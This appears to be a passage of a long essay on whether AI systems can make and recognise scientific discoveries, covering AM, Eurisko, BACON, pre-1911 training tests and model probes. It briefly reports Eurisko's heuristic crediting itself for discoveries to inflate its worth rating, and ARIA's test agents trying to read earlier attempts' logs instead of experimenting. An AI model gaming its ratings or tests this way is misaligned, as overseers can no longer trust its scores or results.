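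Recognising significance can likewise be defined by a private feeling or by observable behaviour. Nobody else could observe the certainty Poincaré felt on the omnibus, but anyone with access to his notebooks could have seen his plans change when he set out to construct the remaining Fuchsian functions.

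## Inspecting the code of early discovery programs: AM and Eurisko

Poincaré's notebooks could have shown when his plans changed, but not everything that changed them. A computer program can leave a fuller record, because its author can log every step and read the rules that produced it. The rules are easiest to read in the early discovery programs, because people wrote them by hand. The most famous of these programs is AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford. It started from elementary ideas about sets and arrived at prime numbers within about an hour of computing time. AM was an attempt to build the mechanical sieve that Poincaré had doubts about, and Lenat (1976) opens the results chapter of his thesis, *AM*, with those doubts.

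AM had to generate its own examples and choose what to examine, because it had no problem to solve and no data to explain. BACON, another program of the 1970s, instead looked for laws in measurements that its users supplied.

### How AM chose what to do

AM started with 115 concepts, including sets, lists, equality and the operation of joining two sets, but not number or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Lenat filled in about eight slots per concept, which left roughly 2,000 blanks for AM to work on. The definitions were short Lisp programs that tested whether something was an example of the concept. AM could therefore run a definition to find examples, or change it to define something new.

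About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this work. Each had a condition and an action. If very few things passed a test, one rule was to try a weaker version of the test. If a function was interesting, another rule was to look at the inputs that gave extreme outputs. Lenat attached each rule to the most general concept it suited. When AM worked on a concept, it gathered the rules attached to that concept and then those attached to more general ones.

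Filling every slot would have taken days, so AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of primes. Each task had a list of reasons for doing it and a priority between 0 and 1000. AM took the task with the highest priority, ran the relevant heuristics until they finished or the time ran out, and returned to the agenda. The heuristics could fill in a slot, create a concept or propose another task. When a heuristic proposed a task already on the agenda, the task's priority rose sharply if the reason was new and slightly if it wasn't.

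Each concept also had a numerical worth, which affected the priority of tasks involving it. Lenat chose the starting values. A concept's worth fell slowly over time and rose when a heuristic found something interesting about it, such as an unexpected link with another concept. This was an early measure of interestingness, cruder than those that followed.

Access to AM's code lets a reader check what Lenat's descriptions of the program mean. Lenat wrote that AM became "very excited" about some results, and explained in a footnote that this meant its top task had a priority of at least 700. AM could also print its reasons. When a user asked why it proposed to generalise equality, it printed that few randomly chosen objects had turned out to be equal. This was true and had triggered the rule. But Lenat (1976) explained in *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search*, the text of his thesis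 talk, that AM treated a reason as just a token. It could test whether two reasons were the same and print them for the user, but it could do almost nothing else with them.

### From equal lists to Goldbach's conjecture

AM's route to numbers began with that scarcity of equal objects. Under its definition of equality, two lists were in effect equal if their first elements were equal and the rest of the lists were equal too. AM weakened definitions by deleting parts of them. When it deleted the comparison of first elements, the remaining procedure removed elements from both lists, one at a time, and checked that the lists ran out together, which tests whether they have the same length. Deleting the other condition gave a test of whether two lists have the same first element, which led to no further discoveries.

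AM then applied a heuristic called CANONIZE to look for a standard form for lists, such that two lists had the same length exactly when their standard forms were identical. AM ran experiments to find out what the standard form had to preserve. Reordering the elements never affected the length test, but adding a duplicate did, so the standard form had to be a bag, an unordered collection that allows repeats. The test result didn't depend on what the elements were, so AM replaced them all with the symbol T. The alphabet, for example, became a bag of 26 Ts. Lenat told AM to call these bags "Numbers".

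AM developed arithmetic by restricting its existing operations to the new bags. Joining a bag of three Ts to a bag of two gives a bag of five, so joining bags became addition. AM reached multiplication in four ways, including replacing every T in one bag with a copy of the other bag and joining the copies. A heuristic for inverting interesting operations then produced all the ways of factoring a number, and these led to the concept of divisors.

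Next, AM applied the heuristic about extreme outputs. It defined the sets of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. The first set was empty and the second contained only 1, so AM lowered their worths. The numbers with two divisors are the primes, but AM found no pattern when it first examined them. But it found that the numbers with three divisors, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49, were all perfect squares whose square roots had two divisors. AM raised the worths of the concepts involved because of this connection.

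A mathematician can see why the connection holds. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to give the number, as 2 and 6 do for 12, so a number can have an odd count of divisors only if one of them pairs with itself. AM couldn't look for this explanation because it had only the examples and no concept of proof. It spent several more tasks on the conjecture's ramifications but made no progress.

Once AM had the concept of primes, it returned to the ways of factoring a number and found that exactly one used only primes. Lenat renamed this conjecture the unique factorisation theorem. AM tried the same approach with addition, which produced "hordes of boring conjectures", so it narrowed the search to special cases such as even numbers. It found that every even number it tried was a sum of primes. Lenat renamed this Goldbach's conjecture, after the eighteenth-century conjecture that every even number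 above 2 is the sum of two primes.

The thesis's task list, however, doesn't limit AM's version to two primes. Without that limit the statement is trivial, since every even number is a sum of 2s. Lenat specified pairs of primes in his talk, so the list probably abbreviates what happened. But a reader who sees "Goldbach's conjecture" is unlikely to check which statement the program had.

AM rated the conjecture low, on the grounds that primes have no close connection with addition. Lenat also thought it useless, and was unhappy when AM later tried to apply it to geometry. But that attempt produced one of the two AM ideas he considered totally new and unexpected: any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees (if 0 and 1 count as prime).

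### Numbers with unusually many divisors

AM's other unexpected idea came from looking at the opposite extreme from primes. A number is "maximally divisible" if it has more divisors than any smaller number. If *d*(*n*) is the number of divisors of *n*, this means that

*d*(*m*) < *d*(*n*) for every *m* < *n*

The first such numbers are 1, 2, 4, 6, 12 and 24, which have 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 divisors respectively. The number 3 is not on the list because it has no more divisors than 2, and the numbers between 6 and 12 are not because none has more divisors than 6.

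The prime factors of these numbers follow a pattern. A larger example is 5,040, which is 2⁴ × 3² × 5 × 7. Adding one to each exponent and multiplying the results gives its number of divisors, 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60. Raising the exponent of 2 by one doubles a number, while raising the exponent of 7 by one makes it seven times larger, so the way to get many divisors while keeping a number small is to give small primes large exponents. Lenat worked out that the exponents are roughly inversely proportional to the logarithms of the primes. For 5,040, adding one to each exponent and multiplying by the natural logarithm of its prime gives 3.5, 3.3, 3.2 and 3.9, which are fairly close.

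Lenat's two accounts differ slightly on how much of this AM did. In the thesis, he credits AM with noticing a regularity when it factored the numbers. In the talk, he said only that AM suggested "something like this relationship", and added that AM could not precisely formulate interesting statements about such concepts by itself. He derived the formulas by hand, one of them with help from the mathematician Paul Erdős. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity, though their results only partly overlapped.

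This episode is the best evidence that AM could recognise significance. Lenat didn't know about Ramanujan's work, so he could not have deliberately steered AM towards it. With familiar concepts, he worried that a programmer may unknowingly build in hints, as Krenn and colleagues later did about rediscovered laws. He also thought AM was wasting its effort, since primes seemed to him infinitely more valuable. AM's reasons for continuing were that the numbers had a simple definition, were extremes of an interesting operation, were the converse of primes, and were neither very common, nor very rare, nor very regular. Lenat came to accept that AM had been right.

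But a program that is programmed to pursue extremes will sometimes be right when its author is wrong. Lenat recalled dozens of other occasions when AM seemed to be making no progress and was in fact making none. He counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

### How good were the worth ratings?

By Lenat's count, AM defined about 200 new concepts. He judged about 130 acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might reasonably have considered them, and about two dozen of these significant. The other 60 or 70 were worthless. One of these compared two objects and inserted the answer, true or false, into a third. AM also composed the operation of composition with itself, then did the same with the result, producing an operation that took five others as inputs and had almost no use. The counts are rough. In his talk, two months before the thesis, Lenat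 gave a total of about 135 new concepts and called half of them losers.

AM's ratings mostly agreed with his. According to *Evaluating AM* (1978), a revised thesis chapter, AM ended up rating all but two of the worthless concepts far below the better ones. It also spent an average of only 1.5 tasks on each worthless concept, about half as many as on each better one.

This agreement is weaker evidence of foresight. AM revised its rating of a concept's worth as it investigated the concept, so the final ratings partly recorded what it had already found. AM was much worse at judging concepts before it investigated them. It spent time on the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2, and Lenat admitted that a person would have quickly seen many of its projects as dead ends. Lenat had also written the heuristics and was the only judge of the results, so some agreement was to be expected.

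Lenat's experiments are more informative because he changed parts of AM and observed the effects. In one, he set every concept's starting worth to 200. AM made largely the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long, and many of the worths returned to roughly their usual values. Good reasons for particular tasks evidently mattered more than the starting worths, which helped mainly when AM had no such reasons.

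Disrupting the agenda did more damage. When AM chose at random from the top 20 or so tasks, its rate of discovery fell to about a third. Lenat then equalised the worths, kept every task however low its priority, and let AM choose at random from the whole agenda. Progress became at least a hundred times slower, and AM's apparent intelligence "totally collapsed". This supports Poincaré's claim that most combinations are worthless, but counts against his doubt about mechanical sieves, since even a crude one greatly sped up AM's progress.

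Another experiment showed that AM depended on the concept of equality to discover numbers. When Lenat removed that concept, AM never recovered it or found numbers another way. It instead produced boring results about different kinds of lists and sets. AM could reach multiplication in several ways, but all of them required numbers.

Lenat also tested whether the heuristics were as general as their labels suggested. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had pointed out that calling a set of rules "Operation heuristics" doesn't make them useful for every operation. So Lenat gave AM about twenty concepts from plane geometry and no new heuristics. AM then defined congruent and similar triangles, among other things. This is reasonable evidence that the rules worked across elementary mathematics, though not much further.

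AM's runs usually ended because it ran out of memory, but its progress was already slowing. As its concepts moved further from the ones Lenat had supplied, fewer specific heuristics applied to them, and AM ended up studying primes with rules written for sets. It could not write better rules. Lenat acknowledged that AM had proposed a couple of great concepts but couldn't develop them well, and that its best ideas led to results only after he worked on them by hand.

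### Undocumented code and the help of Lisp

Most of this evidence depends on Lenat's description of his own program. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared the general account in Lenat's thesis with its more detailed appendices. They argued that AM could not have worked in quite the simple, uniform way the general account described, and that some important steps seemed to depend on code Lenat had not documented. Other researchers therefore could not tell which of AM's ideas had produced the results.

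Lenat accepted much of the criticism. He maintained that he had described the agenda correctly, but agreed that he had not explained some of the rules in enough detail. The heuristics he had listed separately were often parts of one large piece of code. He had already written in his thesis that he would have liked to record how much each heuristic contributed, but couldn't because the rules were too interwoven to trace separately.

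Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because it behaved in new and interesting ways, but a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain that behavior. Lenat's thesis experiments were a start, but he left the most relevant kind, systematically removing heuristics, for later.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown replied to Ritchie and Hanna and offered a new explanation of AM's success, which Lenat had also set out in *EURISKO*. AM worked by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to the Lisp definition of one mathematical concept often gave the definition of another. For example, AM got from equality to equal length by deleting one condition. Many other languages would have needed a longer definition, and most deletions from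 a long program break it.

Lenat discovered how much AM's success had depended on Lisp when he tried to make a program improve its own heuristics. Unlike AM's mathematical concepts, heuristics were long when written in Lisp and did not fit the language naturally. The changes that had turned one good mathematical concept into another almost always made good heuristics useless. He also played down AM's discovery of arithmetic, because he had supplied the concept of a bag, which is the natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication.

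AM's discoveries may still be genuine, since human mathematicians also benefit from good notation that someone else invented. But they can notice when a notation has stopped helping and look for a better one, which AM could not do. The Lisp explanation also makes AM's high proportion of sensible concepts weaker evidence of good judgement, because it was partly due to a language that made such concepts easy to find.

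### Who turned the bags into numbers?

Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko to find out why they stalled. In his view, a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts to find more. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) writes that some of AM's heuristics met this condition. One of them restricted operations to special cases, and AM could restrict the results again.

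CANONIZE, the heuristic that led to numbers, AM's most impressive step, did not meet this standard. AM used it successfully only once. Haase found that it could detect only a few simple differences between lists, such as the order of their elements or the presence of extra ones. A bag of identical Ts had no further structure of this kind, so CANONIZE had nothing left to work on after its first success.

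Haase also objected that CANONIZE had not really produced the concept of number. The number five is what all collections of five things have in common, whereas AM had produced a particular bag of five Ts. Someone who already knew about numbers could take that bag to stand for all those collections. According to Haase, Lenat supplied this connection when he named the bags "Numbers".

Haase anticipated the reply that this is merely a philosophical complaint, since the program might behave just as it would if it had the concept. AM partly did. It had a procedure for turning any list into the bag that represented its size, and its definition of maximally divisible numbers compared the sizes of sets of divisors. To that extent, AM used its numbers to count things. Haase's point about CANONIZE is harder to answer, because it concerns what AM could do next. Someone who has grasped why equal length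 leads to numbers can use the same kind of reasoning to define fractions, by treating 1/2 and 2/4 as equivalent. Haase hoped that his own program, Cyrano, would eventually do something like this, but it had not yet done so.

The thesis records one definite effect of naming on AM itself. If a user renamed a concept while AM was working on it, the program had a 5% chance of going into an infinite loop.

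### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko, AM's successor, represented its heuristics as concepts, so it could modify them and create new ones. Its best-known success was in the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of spaceships under a fixed budget and more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

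Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet of about twenty large ships, similar to what most competitors would bring. Eurisko altered the design, simulated battles, and turned differences between winners and losers into new rules. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In one simulated battle, the losing side's only survivor was a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit. Eurisko made a rule to include such a ship in its fleet, then searched for a ship that could destroy one, in case an opponent did the same.

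Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and roughly every twelve hours Lenat removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that neither could have won alone. On his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, and he recognised the significance of the rest. This is a stronger claim than he made for AM, but Eurisko's task was also easier in one respect. A fleet design matters if it wins battles, which Eurisko could simulate, but there was no comparable test AM could have used to decide which numbers were worth studying.

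Eurisko's discoveries were mainly loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and did no practical harm. We can learn little about naval warfare from these tricks. But Eurisko also derived a more general principle, that the best choice is often nearly but not quite extreme, and this remained useful under the new rules in 1982. That is modest evidence that it had learned something it could use in a new setting.

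Eurisko's worth ratings also had a loophole. One of the program's new heuristics quickly rose to a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, although it had discovered nothing. From the rating alone, it would have seemed to be one of the program's best ideas. Lenat eventually had to put some of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it.

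### From readable rules to neural networks

Lenat compared learning how a program works to learning how a magician does a trick, because both are often disappointing. That disappointment doesn't show that the program understands nothing, since even the best human thinking presumably has some mechanism. Inspection is more useful when it shows what a program cannot do. Haase could tell from how CANONIZE worked that it would not lead to fractions, however long AM ran. Inspection can also show how much the programmer supplied, and whether a high rating reflects a good idea or a rule that assigns credit to itself.

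These methods depend on concepts and rules that a person wrote and named, as Lenat did for the ones AM started with. A neural network doesn't have these. The code for a language model mostly describes how to multiply large arrays of numbers and how to adjust them during training. The same code could run a network that had learned number theory or one that had learned nothing, so you couldn't tell them apart by reading it. What the network has learned is in its numerical settings, which nobody wrote by hand or labeled.

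Researchers can still alter parts of a network and see what changes, much as Lenat did when he removed equality from AM. But Lenat knew where equality was because he had put it there. In a network, researchers first have to find the part they want to test, which may be spread over many components that also have other functions. They then have to label it, and can easily repeat the mistake that Haase saw in "Numbers". A pattern of activity that researchers label "prime" might track primes, or numbers that often appear near the word "prime" in the training text.

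The reasons that AM and language models give for their choices also need different checks. AM's reasons came directly from the rules that had fired, but it could not elaborate on them or defend them. A language model can do both at length, but researchers have no list of rules to check whether the stated reason played any part in the choice.

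## Rediscovering known laws: BACON and the proposed 1911 test

Researchers who can't read a system's rules can give it a problem whose answer they already know and see whether it finds the answer. Such a rediscovery test avoids arguments over whether the result is correct. The classic examples are the BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow developed from the late 1970s. Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, regarded discovery as a kind of problem solving. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) reported that the third version had found forms of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law, the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

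### Three rules and four planets

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, *D*, to its period, *P*, which is the time it takes to complete an orbit. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three rules that BACON needs to find it:

- If two quantities rise together, define their ratio and examine its values.
- If one quantity rises as the other falls, define their product and examine its values.
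- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

The first two columns of numbers below come from the modern values in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019). Distances are in astronomical units (each roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and periods are in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
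| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON forms the ratio *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies the two to get *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. Its value is 1 only because of the units. BACON proposes that *D*³/*P*² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

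These steps don't depend on the numbers being about planets. Once BACON has defined *D*/*P*, it treats the ratio like a measurement, so three simple rules can build complicated formulas.

BACON could also invent quantities that nobody had measured. When a hot substance mixes with a cold one, the final temperature depends partly on what the substances are, but a name such as "mercury" can't go into an equation. BACON therefore used one set of mixtures to work out a number for each substance, which was its specific heat. Langley and Zytkow point out that these numbers were bound to fit the results they came from. But the numbers also helped predict the results of new pairings, such as mercury with alcohol, which wasn't guaranteed. This is probably the closest BACON came to understanding, since it applied what it had found to new cases.

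In their 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*, the four researchers aimed to find mechanisms "sufficient to account for discovery" (quoted in Downes, *Herbert Simon’s Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*). They claimed that the processes, when a computer executes them, "actually make scientific discoveries" (quoted in Heeffer, *Models of Scientific Discovery*). They also claimed to explain how the great discoverers had worked, which could be false even if the processes do make discoveries. They guessed that inferring laws from data takes up only 1 to 10% of a scientist's time, so these methods would leave most of science unexplained.

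### What people had already done for BACON

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, object that BACON began with representations that people had coded by hand. They think that making sense of a confusing situation is fundamental to thinking and can't be separated from the rest, even in principle. So they would not accept the defence that another program could one day supply BACON's tables. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi made a related objection, that such programs solve problems people give them, while a large part of creativity is finding the problem.

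Both objections apply to the Kepler example. The table has a row for the Earth, which makes sense only to someone who already thinks the Earth is a planet orbiting the Sun. Someone also had to pick distance and period from everything astronomers knew about the planets. BACON.3 could discard irrelevant variables, but only from a list that a person had written.

The first version of BACON didn't even have real planets. Its data were three invented ones with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which its programmers admitted they had contrived to fit the law exactly. Heeffer shows that another formula fits these numbers equally well:

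*P* = (11*D*² + 85*D* − 36) / 60

Heeffer asks why BACON didn't find this formula, and answers that the programmers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law. The example is a little unfair, since some formula of this type will fit any three planets at different distances. The formula fails badly on real data, giving Mercury a year of about minus nine days. BACON.3 used figures for six real planets, which would have ruled it out. But a program that mostly multiplies and divides will favor laws made of products and powers. Many laws of physics have that form, so BACON's language helped it, much as Lisp helped AM.

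Snell's law of refraction is a worse case for BACON. The law is that when light passes from one substance into another, the sines of its angles to the perpendicular have a constant ratio. BACON's programmers wrote that they "simply told the system to examine the sines", after which it only had to divide one column by another. Three of the "sines" in the table that Heeffer reproduces are greater than 1, which is impossible, so they can't have come from measurements. Someone seems to have calculated them from the law and applied it the wrong way round.

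### How Kepler and Snell worked

Heeffer's main complaint is historical. For centuries, the standard figures for refraction came from Ptolemy, and those for light passing from air into water fit this formula exactly:

*r* = (33*i* − *i*²) / 4

Here *r* is the angle of refraction in degrees and *i* is the angle of incidence in tens of degrees. The fit is exact because Ptolemy or a later editor smoothed the figures so that each increase was half a degree smaller than the one before. A program that fitted curves to the best historical data would have found this formula instead of Snell's law.

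Kepler worked from a medieval version of the same table, by Witelo, and noticed that the increases shrank too regularly. He told his readers that Witelo must have adjusted his observations to make them orderly. BACON had no rule for checking whether its data were reliable. Kepler then drew the light rays as lines in a diagram and tried about a dozen ratios between line segments, but none worked. Snell and Descartes both read his book, and Heeffer thinks it likely that they found the law by continuing his geometry.

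There is less evidence about how Kepler found his third law. He wrote that the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a calculation went wrong, and that he returned to it on 15 May. It then agreed so well with his seventeen years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations that he thought he was dreaming and had assumed his own conclusion. He published it in a book full of attempts to match the planets to musical and geometrical proportions, which he believed God had used to design the universe. Heeffer concludes that Kepler started from possible proportions and checked them against the data, the reverse of what BACON did. That is plausible, but Kepler never said how he got the idea.

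Heeffer also objects that BACON.3 received angles that appear nowhere in Kepler's tables. This matters less than it sounds, because the slope BACON.3 calculated from those angles for each planet is only the planet's period in another form. The Earth's slope, for example, was 0.986, which is 360 degrees divided by the number of days in a year.

### Simon's replies

Simon had a partial answer to the historical complaint. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, he and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four of them found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. The records of their reasoning showed search methods similar to BACON's. The experiment shows that people can find the law this way, but not that Kepler did. It also can't answer the objections from Chalmers and colleagues or from Csikszentmihalyi,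 because Qin and Simon chose the two columns of numbers and set the problem themselves.

Simon conceded that the BACON programs did not address where data come from. He and Deepak Kulkarni took up the problem with KEKADA, a program that simulated how the biochemist Hans Krebs planned the experiments that led him to the ornithine cycle, by which the body makes urea. This partly answers Csikszentmihalyi's objection, since deciding what to try next is a small case of finding a problem. But Kulkarni and Simon derived KEKADA's rules from a historian's account of Krebs's work, so they knew which experiments had succeeded. Downes adds that Krebs's assistant did all the laboratory work for much of the time, whereas KEKADA modelled a single mind. Programmers also still wrote the representations by hand, so KEKADA does not answer the objection of Chalmers and colleagues.

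Langley and Zytkow, who helped create BACON, also admit that it couldn't adapt its experiments to what it observed and was poor at determining where its laws stopped holding. Zytkow's next program, FAHRENHEIT, tested each law at more and more extreme values until the law failed, then narrowed down the point of failure. In one simulated experiment, it mixed 5 kg of mercury with 0.1 kg of water at 30°C. The law for the final temperature held only if the mercury started between −18°C and 142°C. FAHRENHEIT found similar limits for water at other temperatures and worked out equations for those limits.

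Putting those limits back into the law shows that they are the starting temperatures at which the mixture would end up at 0°C or 100°C, where water freezes or boils. FAHRENHEIT had correct equations for where the law broke down, but those equations didn't include the concepts of freezing and boiling.

### A law or a coincidence?

BACON also had no way to tell an important law from a numerical coincidence. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun roughly follow the Titius–Bode law, 0.4 + 0.3*k*, where *k* is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The formula gives 0.7 for Venus, 1.0 for the Earth and 1.6 for Mars, and works as far out as Uranus, but fails for Neptune. Before anyone knew about Neptune, a program with a generous enough error margin could have accepted this formula alongside Kepler's.

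Kepler's law stands out because of its connection to other physics. If a planet moves in a circle, its acceleration towards the Sun is proportional to *D*/*P*². Kepler's law says that *P*² is proportional to *D*³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/*D*². This is the inverse-square law of gravity, which also applies to moons and falling apples. BACON could have formed the term *D*/*P*², but it did not need to once it had found a constant.

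People can also find a law without knowing its importance. The four successful subjects in Qin and Simon's experiment found one of the most famous laws in astronomy without being told that it concerned planets.

### When the system has read the answer

BACON's programmers may have given it too much help, but they knew what they had given it. A language model's training data includes works by Kepler and Newton and many textbooks about them, so if it produces a famous law, it may just be reproducing what was in that data.

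Disguising the question can make this less likely. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn well-known discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much difference a disguise can make. The experiment gave a language model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings) two accounts of the same findings and asked which one reinterpreted them. One historical example paired Einstein's account of moving bodies with that of Hendrik Lorentz, who had kept the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Replacing the names in the examples with neutral labels lowered the model's accuracy from 87% to 48%, no better than guessing.

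The relativity example was an exception. The model got it right every time, with or without names, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the letters stand for, which suggests that famous equations are hard to hide.

The names probably carried useful meaning as well as prompting memories, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model was only remembering. Two of the five examples were invented, so the model could not have read about them, and its accuracy on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. The exact figures don't mean much, because each example had only 12 trials per condition. A physicist would also find it harder to choose between two theories if arbitrary labels replaced "mass" and "velocity".

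### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, suggests removing the answer from the training data instead. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his proposal to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he thinks AI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve existing ones.

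General relativity would be a much harder test than Kepler's law, because there was no table of numbers to read it off. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had too little data to generalise from, and couldn't have deduced his starting assumptions because deduction itself needs assumptions. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have made a leap to a new explanation, which philosophers call abduction. He accepts that a language model might do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it is structurally incapable of the leap. The point about too little data is a good argument against BACON, which could do nothing without columns of figures, but it is less convincing against language models, which train on arguments and thought experiments as well as measurements.

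The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and predicted that the Sun would bend starlight. A complete archive would therefore give the model the problem and some of the most important ideas for solving it. The model would only have to finish a project that Einstein had started, so Csikszentmihalyi's objection would still apply.

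Several groups have trained models on old text, but the models are still far from passing the 1911 test. The closest attempt is Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. The science journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hla described phenomena to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, a source of the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. The model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it did not develop this further, and most of its answers failed.

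Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* reports that the model, after seeing a few examples, solved some very simple programming problems, although it could not have read about computer programs. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but one changed character is very little evidence.

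These projects also show how hard it is to keep later information out of a model. An earlier, smaller version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one had learned about the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to library records that gave every issue of a journal the date of its first issue. These leaks allowed the model to answer a question about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts into the text of old books. Talkie's developers used a modern language model to grade its answers, which they admit influenced its behaviour.

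Measured leakage was low. TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers about only 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but also about only 6.2% of events before it. Its training data may therefore contain more text from after the cutoff than its answers show. For the 1911 test, a single leaked page on curved spacetime would matter far more than a thousand pages on later politics.

The failures so far are little evidence of what AI can do in principle. These models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026 and were trained on much less text, most of it wrong for this purpose. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up about 0.1% of TypewriterLM's training text, and nearly all the rest is general books in English, while Einstein published his main papers in German. A model may also learn a period's style without its theories. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*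 (2026) gave a very small model extra training on Earth-centred astronomy. The model's answers became more hedged and speculative, but no more likely to put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

Another option is to invent a world whose laws nobody has written about, so the answers aren't in the training data. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has AI agents run experiments in simulated worlds to work out their hidden rules. In early runs where the logs of previous attempts were visible, agents sometimes tried to read them instead of doing experiments.

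### What a success would prove

If a model with no leaks in its training data derived general relativity from the physics of 1911, neither memory nor curve fitting would plausibly explain the result. This would be strong evidence that AI can form a deep new theory, and against Zahavy's claim that language models cannot. It would be weaker evidence of understanding, because the examiners would recognise the right equations even if the model had reached them through muddled reasoning. They would need to ask further questions, such as why Einstein's 1911 paper predicted only half as much bending of starlight as his final theory. A model that understood its result should be able to explain where the other half comes from.

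Matching equations isn't enough, because two different theories can share a formula, as Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity did. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Lorentz explained the failure of experiments to detect the ether by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move through it. Einstein's theory has the same formula for the shrinking, but he took it to be a fact about space and time and did not need the ether.

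A success would show even less about whether the model can recognise significance, because the examiners would do most of the recognising. They would choose general relativity as the target, run the model as many times as they could, and stop when they saw what they were looking for. Machina Mirabilis's remark about pulses of light already has this problem, since it stands out among the failures only because we know about photons. In the same way, AM's bags of Ts looked like numbers to Lenat because he already knew about numbers. If the model had returned to the remark without prompting and asked what experiment could detect a single pulse, that would have been some evidence that it saw why the idea mattered.

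## Controlled experiments on what models grasp

Researchers who already know the answer to a problem can use it to test a model's understanding. They can train a model to do one task well, then give it a second task that is easy only for a system that has grasped what underlies the first. They can also ask a model to use a concept it has just defined correctly. We would expect a person who passed the first part of either test to pass the second, but AI models from a year or two ago often failed it. It is less clear how far this is still true.

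### From orbits to forces

Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing about gravity, and Newton later found the law that explained why the predictions worked. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions became extremely accurate, even for solar systems not in its training data. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming each planet stays where it is.

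To find out what the network relied on, the team used what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another. Someone who sees three points in a straight line and expects the fourth to be on the same line has a bias towards straight lines. The probe has five steps:

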